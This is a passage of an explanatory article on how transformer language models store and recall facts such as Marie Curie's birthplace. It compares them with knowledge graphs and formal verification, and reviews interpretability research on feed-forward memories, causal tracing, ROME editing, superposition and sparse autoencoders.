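# Implicit representations, symbolic reasoning and the verification of facts in large language models

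## What does it mean for a fact to be implicit, and what would a formal check require?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting which piece of text comes next. If asked where Marie Curie was born, ChatGPT or Claude will almost certainly answer Warsaw. Nobody wrote that fact into either program. The answer comes from a very large set of numbers, which a training procedure adjusted step by step on a very large body of text. Older software for handling knowledge, such as databases and logic programs, stores written statements that people can look up, correct one at a time and apply rules of inference to. Whether this difference prevents language models from reasoning with symbols, or prevents people from formally verifying the facts in them, depends on what "implicit", "symbolic" and "formally verify" mean, and first of all on what is inside the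 program.

### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all large language models use the transformer, a design from 2017. GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, has the same main parts as its successors but is tiny by present standards, so we can count its parts.

The program first cuts text into tokens, which can be whole words, parts of words such as "-ing", or punctuation marks. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) says that GPT-2 has a fixed vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The model stores an embedding for each token, which is a list of numbers, or vector. GPT-2's embeddings have 768 numbers each. Quanta Magazine's *How ‘Embeddings’ Encode What Words Mean* gives 4,096 for Llama 3 and 12,288 for GPT-3. GPT-2 also adds a vector for the token's position in the text.

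The vectors then go through a stack of layers, twelve in this case, each with two working parts. Attention carries information from one position to another. It scores how well the current position matches each position up to that point, turns the scores into shares that add up to one, and adds in material from those positions in those proportions. This is how the vector at "in", in the phrase "Marie Curie was born in", can come to carry something about Curie. The feed-forward block works on a single position: it multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a simple non-linear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by another matrix. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe both parts as additions to a running total:

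> vector after the layer = vector before the layer + attention's contribution + feed-forward block's contribution

The hidden vector is the running total at a given token and layer. In the standard account, set out in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026), the model rescales the hidden vector after the last layer and multiplies it by one more matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising the number e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. As an invented example, suppose the only possible tokens after "Marie Curie was born in" were "Warsaw", with a score of 5, "Paris", with 3, and "Poland", with 1. Their probabilities would be about 87, 12 and 1.6 per cent. The program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it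 to the text and repeats the process.

Engineers call the numbers in all these matrices the weights, or parameters. The smallest GPT-2 has 124,439,808 of them, according to *Pretraining and adapting a language model on a dependency-free stack* (2026), which rebuilds the model from scratch. The embedding table holds 38.6 million (50,257 times 768) and the twelve layers hold about 85 million. GPT-3 has more than a hundred billion parameters.

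At the start of that rebuilding, the weights were random draws from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.02. Everything the finished model can state about Warsaw, or anything else, came from training. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) describes the procedure. The program estimates the next token in a piece of real text, compares the estimate with the token that actually follows, and shifts the weights so that this token becomes more probable in that context and the others less probable. It repeats this over hundreds of billions of words. One effect is that tokens from similar contexts end up with similar vectors, so the vector for "dog" is closer to the one for "cat" than to the one for "chair". Next-token training never tests whether the text is true. Many developers later train the model further on human ratings of its answers, which adjusts the same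 weights.

### One fact in two forms

A knowledge base stores "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw" as a triple of subject, relation and object, written (Marie Curie, born in, Warsaw). *LogosKG* (2026) gives the usual formal definition, in which a knowledge graph consists of a set E of entities, a set R of relation types and a set T of triples. Each triple takes its subject and object from E and its relation from R. The graph holds a fact if and only if the fact's triple is in T. Deleting one triple leaves all the others unchanged.

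Wikidata, the public knowledge base that serves Wikipedia, adds a lot of record-keeping to this. *Wikidata Data Model*, by Odell, Lemus-Rojas and Brys, explains it using Curie's entry. She is item Q7186, and a namesake would have a different number. The statement about her Nobel Prize in Physics links Q7186 to the prize's number through the property "award received". It has qualifiers for the date, the other laureates and the prize money, and a reference with a web address and retrieval date. If an editor leaves out the reference, the site flags the statement. Wikibase, the software that runs Wikidata, also keeps a counter for each entry that goes up with every change, and records the time of the latest change. The fact of her birthplace can likewise have an address, a source and an edit history.

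The language model has nothing that corresponds to Q7186, Wikidata's identifier for Marie Curie. Instead of a triple, it has a disposition to assign a high probability to "Warsaw" after the words "Marie Curie was born in". After "The birthplace of Marie Curie is", it produces another set of probabilities, which may not agree with the first. The same weights are also used for sentences about radium, Paris and football, so changing some of them to edit the fact about Curie may change other answers too. The model also keeps no record of where the fact came from, because training added up the small effects of every page that mentioned her birth without recording the sources.

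Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, uses the philosophical distinction between dispositional attitudes, such as a sleeping person's belief that Paris is the capital of France, and occurrent attitudes, which are active at the moment. He places a neural network's dispositional attitudes in its weights and its occurrent attitudes in its activations, the numbers it computes on a particular run, which include the hidden vectors. On this account, the Warsaw fact is always in the weights but is in the hidden vectors only when a prompt activates it.

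A system holds a fact implicitly when its behaviour accords with the fact but no separate part of the system states it. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, used a thermostat to explain the idea. One can interpret a thermostat as following the rule "turn on the furnace below 70 degrees", yet the rule appears nowhere in the device. A fact held implicitly can still be present and definite. Chalmers also uses a thermostat, and grants it modest representations, such as that the temperature is now 60 degrees. Implicit facts may also become readable in the future, though Chalmers conceded in 2025 that no broad and reliable method yet existed for listing the propositions that an AI system holds.

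### Inference by shape alone

Harnad's thermostat is part of a longer argument about what counts as symbolic. He defines a symbol system as having arbitrary physical marks, both simple ones and strings built from them. (He calls the marks tokens, in a wider sense than the pieces of text above.) Explicit rules, which are themselves strings of marks, govern how the marks are combined. The rules depend only on the shape of the marks, not their meaning, yet one can interpret the whole system consistently as being about something. Harnad lists eight such properties and requires all of them, because otherwise almost anything would qualify.

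For example, SHRDLU, a program Terry Winograd wrote at MIT in 1968, took English commands about a simulated table of blocks. One of its written axioms was that no two blocks can occupy the same place, and a programmer could find that axiom in the code.

Curie's birthplace will do for a worked case. Take one rule: from (x, born in, y) and (y, located in, z), infer (x, born in, z). Then

```
(Marie Curie, born in, Warsaw)
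(Warsaw, located in, Poland)
therefore: (Marie Curie, born in, Poland)
```

A machine can carry out this step without any notion of births or cities. It matches the first triple to the pattern, which sets x to "Marie Curie" and y to "Warsaw", finds "Warsaw" again at the head of the next triple, and copies "Poland" into the result. The step would work the same way if all the names were replaced with nonsense syllables.

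The step is also valid if the second premise is (Warsaw, located in, France), even though the conclusion is then false, because validity concerns only whether the conclusion follows from the premises. Reasonable premises can cause problems too. The Nobel Prize's page *Marie Curie* gives her birthplace as "Warsaw, Russian Empire (now Poland)". In 1867, when Curie was born, the correct second premise was (Warsaw, located in, Russian Empire), from which the rule derives a different country of birth. To fix this, someone has to notice that "located in" needs a date, which cannot be learned from the rule itself, and then rewrite the rule.

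### What a formal check consists of

Formal verification uses this kind of inference as a test. It needs a specification, which states in a formal language what must hold; a system or statement that the specification applies to; and a proof, in steps small enough for a machine to check each one.

The usual classroom example of a formal check is a program that sorts lists of numbers. The specification might be that, for every input list, the output contains the same items in ascending order. The proof is a finite series of lines. Each line is an axiom or an assumption, or follows from earlier lines by a stated rule, so the checker only has to compare the form of the lines. If the proof passes, the program sorts every list correctly, including the infinitely many that no one will try. But the proof guarantees only what the specification states. If the specification left out the words "the same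 items", a program that always returns an empty list would meet it.

*On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation* (2026) points out that in formal theorem proving, a candidate proof counts only once a proof checker has verified it. It doesn't matter whether a mathematician wrote the proof or a neural network guessed it.

People use "verify" for several weaker procedures, which causes a good part of the confusion about language models. One of these is testing, which means running a system on some inputs and checking the results. A sorting program that handles 1,000 lists correctly may still fail on the next. If those lists were a random sample, we can say with 95 per cent confidence that the true failure rate is below about 0.3 per cent. That is enough for many purposes, but it only limits how often the program fails, and it assumes that future inputs will resemble the sample. The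 model's 87 per cent for "Warsaw" in the example above doesn't provide even that limit, because it is the probability of a continuation and nobody has counted how often such answers are right.

Fact-checking compares a statement with evidence. *LogosKG* reviews systems that use knowledge graphs as "verifiers" by linking a claim to the triples that support it. The result depends on what the graph contains. *Multi-Sourced, Multi-Agent Evidence Retrieval for Fact-Checking* (2026) argues that most such methods assume the graph contains all the necessary evidence, which is rarely true in real-world use, where claims may concern obscure or changing matters. Under a strict closed-world assumption, if a graph lacks Curie's birthplace, the claim that she was born in Warsaw is treated as false, although the sensible verdict is that the graph doesn't settle the question.

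One can combine the methods. A machine can prove that the triple (Marie Curie, born in, Warsaw) belongs to the database T, and that proof is as good as any in mathematics. But it proves only what the database contains. It does not prove that Curie was born in Warsaw, because her actual birth on 7 November 1867 is an event outside T, and no one has a formal specification for it.

### A source for a statement, or a link to the world

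People use "grounding" here for two demands, epistemic and referential. Coelho Mollo and Millière found five senses of the word in the literature, these two along with sensorimotor, relational and communicative grounding. Epistemic grounding concerns support from a body of information such as a knowledge base, and it is the sense that matters when a chatbot cites a page. Referential grounding concerns whether an internal state is about a thing in the world, for example whether anything inside the model refers to the city of Warsaw. From here on, "grounding" will mean support from an identifiable source, and "reference" the link between a word and the thing it names.

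Having a source for a statement is different from being able to refer to what the statement is about. A program that copies Curie's birthplace from the Nobel page has a source for its statement, whether or not it understands what a city is. A lifelong resident of Warsaw who misremembers which house Curie was born in can still refer to the house, but has no source for the claim.

Researchers disagree about whether the words a language model produces refer to things in the world. Harnad illustrates the problem with someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, who goes endlessly from one meaningless string to the next. Quanta Magazine similarly describes embeddings as coordinates that refer only to each other. Alvarado goes furthest in *What Large Language Models Know* (2024), arguing that because the design leaves reference out, even a model's true sentences are true by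 accident, and its errors are consequences of the design. (His essay also says that models take in ready-made word vectors from an earlier system, but GPT-2 and its successors learn their own.) Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that some models, especially those trained on human feedback, do have the causal and historical relations to the world that reference requires, even if they have only had text. They do not claim that such models understand anything. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) takes a middle position, that any reference in a model derives from the traces that human reference has left in language. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) dismisses the demand for reference as a "myth".

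Alvarado's argument shows less about factual error than he wants it to. A statement has to be about Curie to be false about her, so false statements are poor evidence that reference is missing. Harnad originally posed the grounding problem for symbol systems. "Q7186" is a string of characters, and the knowledge base that contains it has no more contact with Curie than the dictionary has with China. Any advantage the triple has over the weights comes from its address, source and edit history, not from reference.

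### The three claims

*The Structure-Content Trade-off in Knowledge Graph Retrieval* (2025) states the common view that models store knowledge implicitly in their parameters, and that this limits their ability to verify facts or to reason explicitly over external knowledge. Three claims are closely related to this view, and each needs its own evidence.

Calling a model's representations implicit is a claim about how the model stores facts. The claim would be false if, for each fact the model can output, someone could find a separate part that records it, and could read and change that part on its own.

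The claim that a model lacks symbolic reasoning is about how it processes information, and it does not follow from the claim about how it stores facts. Harnad did hold that neural networks fail his definition of a symbol system, because their patterns of connection do not decompose and recombine according to a formal syntax. But he was writing in 1990, when by his own account neither networks nor symbolic programs had moved much beyond toy tasks, and he proposed a hybrid in which networks supply the symbols. Experiments are needed to determine whether a transformer with billions of weights has learned something that meets the definition, or comes close enough to serve the same function.

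The claim that facts cannot be formally verified does not follow from their being stored implicitly, because a proof checker checks only the proof, not the system that produced it. Explicit storage would not refute the claim either, since Wikidata allows contradictory statements, each with its own reference, and at most one of them can be right. The meaning of the claim also depends on what is to be proved, which could be that a conclusion follows from given premises, that a network's output stays within certain bounds for every permitted input, or that a woman was born in a certain city. People know how to write a specification for at least the first two.

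## How does a transformer store and recall a fact?

Since about 2020, researchers have looked for separate parts of the network that store individual facts. Much of this work used two fairly small models, the largest GPT-2 (48 layers, 1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (28 layers, 6 billion parameters). This work produced a fairly detailed account of how a fact such as Curie's birthplace gets from the weights into the output. Later experiments supported part of that account and led researchers to revise the rest.

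### From "Marie Curie" to "Warsaw"

Attention uses only the current and earlier words, so at "Curie" in "Marie Curie was born in" the model has no information yet about what the sentence will cover, such as her birth, her prizes or her husband. One solution is to gather many facts about her at that point and pick one later. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) found that GPT-2 and GPT-J do roughly this.

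On their account, the feed-forward blocks of the early layers add attributes of the subject to the hidden vector at its last token, a process they call enrichment. The vector at "Curie" would gain features such as physics, Poland and Warsaw. Attention then carries the relation from "was born" to the last position, "in", where the model predicts the next token. In the upper layers, attention at that position uses the relation to extract the matching attribute from the subject's vector and add it to the vector at "in". The model's final matrix then gives "Warsaw" a high score.

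To test the order in which information reaches the last position in a prompt, they took about 1,200 prompts per model that the model completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by". They then blocked attention from the last position to the subject's tokens in a few neighbouring layers at a time. In the middle and upper layers, this cut the probability of the right answer by up to 60 per cent. Blocking attention to the other words cut it by 35 to 45 per cent, with the largest drop in earlier layers, so the relation reaches the last position before the subject's attribute does.

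The researchers measured enrichment by multiplying the subject's hidden vector by the final matrix, as if the model stopped at that layer, and listing the 50 highest-scoring tokens. For "Iron Man" at layer 40 of GPT-2, the list included "Marvel", "Stark" and "armor". They then calculated what share of the listed tokens, excluding common words, also occurred in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. This share rose through the layers to nearly half. Switching off ten consecutive feed-forward blocks early in the network reduced it by about 88 per cent, while switching off attention instead reduced it by less than 30 per cent.

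The evidence for the last step is less complete. In 68.2 per cent of GPT-2's prompts, the answer was the top token in at least one attention layer's contribution to the last position. The answer ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's own vector at that point, so attention had done more than copy that vector's top token. But the test found no such contribution in nearly a third of the prompts. The final matrix also gives only an approximate reading of vectors from earlier layers, as the researchers acknowledge.

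### The feed-forward block as a key-value memory

The idea that feed-forward blocks supply the attributes goes back to Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. These blocks hold about two thirds of a typical transformer's parameters outside the embeddings. Leaving out some constants, a block computes

> FF(x) = f(x · Kᵀ) · V

Here x is the hidden vector, each row of the matrix K is a key, and the matching row of V is its value. The block compares x with each key by multiplying them number by number and adding up the products. The function f, in its simplest form, turns negative totals into zero and leaves the others unchanged. This gives each key a coefficient. The block then multiplies each value by its key's coefficient and outputs the sum.

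*Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still uses this formula, with the constants restored, and puts the usual number of pairs at four times the length of the hidden vector. The smallest GPT-2 therefore has 3,072 pairs in each layer and 36,864 in all.

Suppose a hidden vector has only five numbers, each with a plain meaning, and the block has two keys. The constant for each key is −1, so one matching name is not enough to activate that key.

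```
                     Marie  Pierre  Curie  Warsaw  Paris
x at "Curie"           1      0       1      0       0

key 1                  1      0       1      0       0     2 − 1 = 1
key 2                  0      1       1      0       0     1 − 1 = 0

value 1                0      0       0      3       0     times 1
value 2                0      0       0      0       3     times 0

x after the block      1      0       1      3       0
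```

Key 1 matches, so the block adds value 1 and the vector now points partly towards "Warsaw". If the text had said "Pierre Curie", key 2 would have matched and the block would have added "Paris", where he was born.

In this toy example, the fact about Marie sits in a single weight, the 3 in value 1. Beckmann (2026), in *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features*, says that this can happen in the simplest case. Real models store more features than they have dimensions, so a feature is usually a direction spread over many numbers. He argues that the account still holds, because the weights then link directions instead of single neurons. He also points out that one can read any matrix multiplication as retrieving stored rows or as combining inputs into new outputs, and both readings give the same numbers. The formula alone therefore cannot show that the block is a memory, since that depends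 on what the keys respond to in a trained model.

Geva and colleagues examined keys and values in a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles. They sampled 160 of its 65,536 keys, found the 25 pieces of training text that produced the highest coefficient for each, and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every key. In the lower layers the patterns were mostly shallow, such as text ending in the word "substitutes", while keys in the upper layers tended to respond to topics such as television shows. The values were harder to interpret. From layer 11 upwards, a value's top-ranked token matched the next word of its key's best example in up to 3.5 per cent of cases. This is far above the 0.0004 per cent expected by chance, but most values still had no clear prediction.

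The same experiments were also evidence against the idea of one slot per fact. A typical input activated between 10 and 50 per cent of a layer's 4,096 pairs. In at least 68 per cent of cases, the layer's top prediction differed from the top prediction of every individual value. The students found patterns in text, which do not show that any key stood for a person or any value for a birthplace.

### Damaging and restoring a fact

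Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, went looking for facts about named things. Their first method, causal tracing, runs the model three times on the same prompt. For Curie it would go like this:

1. The model processes "Marie Curie was born in" normally, and the researchers save every hidden vector.
2. They add random noise to the embeddings of "Marie Curie", three times as large as the embeddings' own spread, and run the model again. The probability of "Warsaw" drops.
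3. They repeat the noisy run but put back one saved vector, at one token and one layer, and let the model continue from there. If the probability of "Warsaw" recovers, that vector carried information that the answer needs.

Over 1,000 statements in the largest GPT-2, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the single vector at the subject's last token in layer 15 raised it by 8.7 points. Restoring the vector just before the output also had a strong effect, as one would expect, but the effect in the middle of the network was a new finding. In these middle layers, restoring only the feed-forward contribution at the subject's last token raised the probability by up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

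Meng and colleagues concluded that middle feed-forward blocks recall facts about a subject when the model reaches the end of the subject's name. The tracing shows where the information is during a run but not which weights put it there, so they tested that by changing the weights.

### Editing a fact with ROME

The editing method ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) changes only the value matrix, W, which is the second matrix in one feed-forward block. It treats the whole list of coefficients that a subject produces as that subject's key, k, whereas the 2020 account gave each row its own key. W turns this key into an output, Wk. The method takes three steps to give Curie a false birthplace, such as Paris.

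The first is to find her key, k\*, by running the model on her name after 50 short random texts and averaging the coefficients at the last token. Next comes an output v\* that would make the model answer "Paris". The method finds it by trial and adjustment, without touching the weights, while holding the model's continuation of "Marie Curie is a" close to what it was. Finally, the method replaces W with

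> Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

The edit adds a column of numbers times a row of numbers, which is what "rank one" means. In the smallest GPT-2, the edited matrix has about 2.4 million entries. The edit could change nearly all of them, but the 3,840 numbers in the column and row determine the whole change. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) uses this structure to work out which layer of a model someone has edited.

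By the formula, the edited matrix gives exactly v\* for Curie's key. For any other key k, the output moves by a share of the same change:

> Ŵk − Wk = (v\* − Wk\*) × (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk / (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*

In the toy example, the keys for Marie and Pierre do not overlap, so without C the share is 1 for Marie and 0 for Pierre. Keys in a real model do overlap, and the matrix C, which Meng and colleagues estimated from Wikipedia text, records how much they usually overlap. Dividing by C makes the change depend less on directions that many subjects share, which reduces the effect on other subjects but does not eliminate it.

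They tested the method on 7,500 false statements in the largest GPT-2. After the edit, the model gave the false answer a higher probability than the true one essentially every time, and in 96.4 per cent of rephrased prompts. For similar subjects that the edit should not have affected, the true answer had the higher probability in 75.4 per cent of cases, compared with 78.1 per cent before. Ordinary further training of one layer inserted the falsehoods equally well but reduced the figure for similar subjects to 40.4 per cent.

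One example edit changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine. The edited model then generated text crediting him with inventing the first vaccine, a claim that was not part of the edit. An edit also changes a fact in only one direction. Changing both "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" takes two edits, whereas a knowledge base needs one triple to answer both questions. These results are one reason to doubt that an edit replaces a fact the way a database update does.

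ROME usually edits layer 6 of GPT-J because causal tracing points there on average. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), by Hase and colleagues, found that editing weights outside the places where tracing locates a fact can also change it. A successful edit therefore shows that changing a matrix can override the model's answer, but it is weak evidence that the model stored the fact in that matrix. The algebra also suggests this, since ROME's edit can add a new key and value to any matrix, and *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) applied the same edit to Mamba, a language model that isn't a transformer.

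In 2023, Geva and colleagues also found that feed-forward blocks help recall facts about the subject, but that much of this happens in earlier layers than previously thought. They found facts in the attention weights as well. Attention consists of several heads that work in parallel, each with its own matrices. In 30.2 per cent of the cases where attention brought out the answer in GPT-2, at least one head's weights already linked the subject to that answer. The figure for GPT-J was 39.3 per cent. The links in GPT-2 were spread across 150 heads.

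### One matrix for a whole relation

None of this explains how the model gets from an enriched vector to the attribute that the sentence asks for. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, proposed that for many relations the remaining layers, complicated as they are, behave almost like one matrix multiplication:

> o ≈ βWs + b

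Here s is the subject's hidden vector at a middle layer, and o is the final vector from which the model predicts the answer. W and b depend on the relation but not on the subject. To estimate W, the researchers measured how much each number in o changes when each number in s changes slightly, and averaged the results over eight example subjects. The factor β corrects for this method's tendency to underestimate the size of the change.

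They then tested on new subjects whether the shortcut gave the same first token as the full model. It did so for most subjects in 48 per cent of the 47 relations. The shortcut did much worse when applied to the subject's embedding, before any enrichment. They could also run it backwards to calculate what change to the vector for Miles Davis would make the model give the guitar as his instrument.

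Where this works, it is the nearest thing in a language model to a general rule for a relation, because one matrix serves for every subject. But it failed for other relations, such as the one from a company to its chief executive. The researchers tested only facts that the model got right, so missing knowledge can't explain the failures. The same network evidently recalls facts of similar form in different ways.

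### How many facts fit

One bit is enough to choose between two equally likely answers, so picking one city out of 4,096 takes 12 bits. Allen-Zhu and Li, in *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.3* (2024), trained models on invented biographies and estimated that they could store about two bits per parameter. At that rate, a birthplace takes six parameters, and the 124 million parameters in the smallest GPT-2 could hold roughly 20 million birthplaces if they were used for nothing else. A model that also has to learn grammar and style from real text has less capacity left for facts.

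Two bits is close to what any design could manage, at least in how the number of parameters grows. If each of F subjects can have any of M values, a network needs a number of parameters proportional to F × log M, however it arranges them. In *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers*, Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025) used explicit formulas to build a feed-forward block (an MLP, or multi-layer perceptron) that achieves this growth rate. The block first turns each key into a short code and then expands the code with a random matrix. The code can be short because the output only has to score higher with the right value than with any other, rather than equal it. A code whose length grows with log M is enough, provided that the values are not bunched too closely together.

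Their blocks needed between 5 and 150 times fewer parameters than an earlier construction by Nichani, Lee and Bietti. Blocks produced by ordinary training needed about 20 times fewer still. That gap shrank to about four times when the researchers trained the two halves of their design instead of calculating them. The construction explains the growth rate, but only part of why trained networks need so few parameters. Blocks with more facts packed into them also tended to be more sensitive to small changes in their input, and were harder for a transformer to retrieve facts from.

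These experiments were all small and synthetic, and they used one-layer transformers. In one of them, the model wrote sentences about authors and books. When Dugan and colleagues replaced its feed-forward block with another that held entirely different facts, the model gave the new facts with over 99 per cent accuracy, and its prediction error on other tokens rose by only about 3 per cent. Swapping the block also scored twice as high as ROME and its successors at changing a tenth of the facts at once. This model therefore stored its facts together in a dedicated block. However, to make transformers rely on such blocks in a simpler recall task, the researchers had to remove the path that carries the hidden vector around the block and fix part of the attention in advance. No full-sized model is known to keep its facts so separate.

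A transformer with a built-in memory of this kind can also recall a fact when no word in the prompt names the relation. Huang, Nichani and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers*, give the example of a prompt that pairs Einstein with Germany and Newton with England and then asks about Marie Curie. The model has to use stored facts twice, first to work out that the relation is nationality and then to answer for Curie. They proved that a one-layer transformer with a fixed, hand-built memory can learn this task from few examples. In their experiments, eight training sequences were often enough, though the training supplied the right relation as an intermediate step.

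### Facts in the geometry of the embeddings

In the key-value account, the facts are stored in the matrices, and a subject's vector is little more than a label for looking them up. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) describes a different arrangement, in which the subject's embedding is itself a sum of codes for its attributes and the feed-forward block only selects among them. Curie's embedding would combine codes for Warsaw, physicist and Polish. Given the words "born in", the feed-forward block would pass on the code for Warsaw and suppress the others.

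They proved that for N subjects and R relations, embeddings whose length grows with R × log N are enough. Then they trained one-layer transformers on random facts about 4,096 invented subjects. With 16 relations, a model with trainable embeddings needed 128 numbers per embedding to learn all 65,536 facts, while one with fixed random embeddings needed 512. The trainable embeddings store facts that would otherwise be in other weights, so the facts still take up space. A table of 4,096 embeddings with 128 numbers each has 524,288 entries. At 12 bits a fact, it holds at most 1.5 bits per entry, in the same range as Allen-Zhu and Li's figure.

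The most direct test was to freeze the trained network, draw new random facts and write them into new subject embeddings. The frozen feed-forward block answered many questions about these facts correctly. A block that stored particular keys and values could not have done so, because it would not have contained the new facts.

The arrangement also predicts how recall should fail when a model has too few dimensions. In such models, 78 to 84 per cent of the errors were answers that were true of the same subject under a different relation, compared with 0.37 per cent expected by chance. An example would be answering "Paris", where Curie worked, when asked where she was born.

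Questions that chain several relations, such as "Where was Marie Curie's husband born?", require a much larger model. If the model must answer at once, the constructions need either a feed-forward block whose width grows with N × R, or embeddings whose length grows with R^k, where k is the number of steps. With 16 relations, R^k is 256 for two steps and 4,096 for three. A model that is allowed to write down the intermediate answer, "Pierre Curie", avoids most of this increase in size, because each step is then a simple question about a new subject.

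Ravfogel and colleagues also looked for the same structure in five ordinary language models with about 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, including versions of Llama and Qwen. For each relation, they trained a linear map from the subject's hidden vector to the answer's entry in the model's final matrix. On facts from Wikipedia and Wikidata that three of the models could recall, the map ranked the right token first in 53 to 55 per cent of cases, compared with 14 to 18 per cent for always guessing the most common answer. It worked best about three quarters of the way through the layers, which fits the older finding that the network builds up the subject's vector layer by layer. The evidence from these models is only correlational. It shows that a linear map can find the answer in the vector, but the experiments showing that a network uses such a code come from the one-layer models.

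## Why can the stored facts not be read off the weights?

The linear maps in the last experiments found answers such as "Warsaw" in a subject's hidden vector, but researchers first had to choose a relation and supply known answers as training examples. Reading facts off the weights would mean using only the file of numbers to produce a list of what the model can state, including facts nobody thought to look for. Anyone can download a list of the facts in Wikidata, but nobody can yet produce one from a language model. Some of the reasons are technical, such as the way a network packs its features together, and others are philosophical, because people disagree about what makes a vector stand for a claim or a city.

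### Three features in two dimensions

A hidden vector would be easiest to read if each feature had its own place in it, so that one number was high for Warsaw and low for everything else. But real models have more features than dimensions, so the features' directions have to overlap, which researchers call superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) studied this in a tiny network, and *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) writes the network as

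> h = Wx, and y = max(Wᵀh + b, 0)

Here x lists how active each feature is, and the matrix W compresses that list into a shorter hidden vector h. The matrix Wᵀ, which is W with its rows and columns swapped, expands h back to the original length. Then b adds a constant to each feature's value, and the last step turns negative numbers into zero. Training adjusts W and b to bring the output y as close to x as possible.

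As an invented example, take three features, "Warsaw", "physics" and "chemistry", and a hidden vector with only two numbers. A plane has room for just two directions at right angles, so three have to overlap. They can share the plane equally if they point 120 degrees apart:

```
Warsaw       ( 1.00,   0.00)
physics      (−0.50,   0.87)
chemistry    (−0.50,  −0.87)
```

The hidden vector is the sum of the directions of the active features. To read a feature back, the network multiplies h by that feature's direction, number by number, and adds up the products. With b set to zero, the results (for Warsaw, physics and chemistry, in that order) are:

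```
active features      h                before max          after max
Warsaw               (1.00, 0.00)     1.0  −0.5  −0.5     1.0  0    0
Warsaw, physics      (0.50, 0.87)     0.5   0.5  −1.0     0.5  0.5  0
all three            (0.00, 0.00)     0     0     0       0    0    0
```

When only one feature is active, the network recovers it perfectly, because the interference with the others is negative and the last step removes that interference. When two are active, the network recovers the right two at half strength. When all three are active, they cancel out, leaving the same vector as when none are. Superposition therefore works well only if most features are inactive most of the time.

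The overlaps in this example are all −0.5. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) collects such overlaps in an "interference matrix", WᵀW, and describes how they grow as a network fits more features into the same space. The network may also leave some features out. In the toy models of *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025), features tended to be either almost fully represented or almost absent, and the more frequent ones were represented better.

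*Toy Models of Superposition* describes the main phenomenon in its toy models as likely to occur in real networks too, including "polysemantic" neurons that respond to several unrelated things, but describes the exact geometry as much less certain. Even the two-dimensional example shows why reading the stored facts is difficult. The first number in h is 1 for Warsaw and −0.5 for both physics and chemistry, so it doesn't stand for any one of them. Someone who knows the three directions can decode h, but the model's file doesn't list them.

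### What sparse autoencoders recover and miss

Sparse autoencoders are the best-known tool for finding the directions. Each is a small extra network that researchers train to reproduce a model's hidden vectors. It passes each vector through a layer with many more units than the vector has entries, and nearly all of those units are zero for any given input. Researchers hope that each unit will come to represent one feature.

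Chalmers discusses a 2024 study in which Templeton and colleagues applied the method to Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. The model's hidden vectors had somewhat more than 10,000 numbers. The largest autoencoder had 34 million units, with only about 100 active at a time. One unit responded to text and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge. When the researchers amplified the matching direction, the model kept talking about the bridge. Other units seemed to match Rwanda, neuroscience and the chemist Rosalind Franklin.

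However, just under half of the units seemed interpretable, and the researchers relied on Claude itself for the interpretations. Only a little over half of London's 32 boroughs had their own unit, and the Golden Gate unit also responded to other bridges. *Language Without Propositions* (2026) reports a higher figure for more recent autoencoders, with people able to interpret 70 to 90 per cent of the features found. But this figure doesn't measure how many features the autoencoders missed, which matters more to someone who wants a complete list. The title of the 2025 paper mentioned earlier, *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, also suggests that the extra network adds less than one might think.

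A more basic limit is that an autoencoder decodes hidden vectors, not weights, so it misses any fact that no text has activated. Chalmers proposes running an autoencoder alongside a model and logging the active features at every token. The log would cover only what the model used in processing that text, and would omit most of what it can state.

### Several routes to the same fact

Reading a fact off the weights would also require knowing where it is stored. Causal tracing, which corrupts a prompt and then restores one part of the computation at a time, seems to locate a fact. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* tested whether that location predicts where an edit with ROME will work best.

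The researchers used 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly. For many of these, tracing pointed to layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, outside the range that people usually edit. They tried to replace each fact with a false one at several different layers, and measured how much of the possible increase in the false answer's probability each edit achieved. If an edit works by overwriting the stored fact, it should do better in the layers where tracing finds that fact. At layer 6, the usual choice for this model, the correlation between the tracing results and edit success was slightly negative, at −0.13, and in most layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer accounted for 94.7 per cent of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8 per cent.

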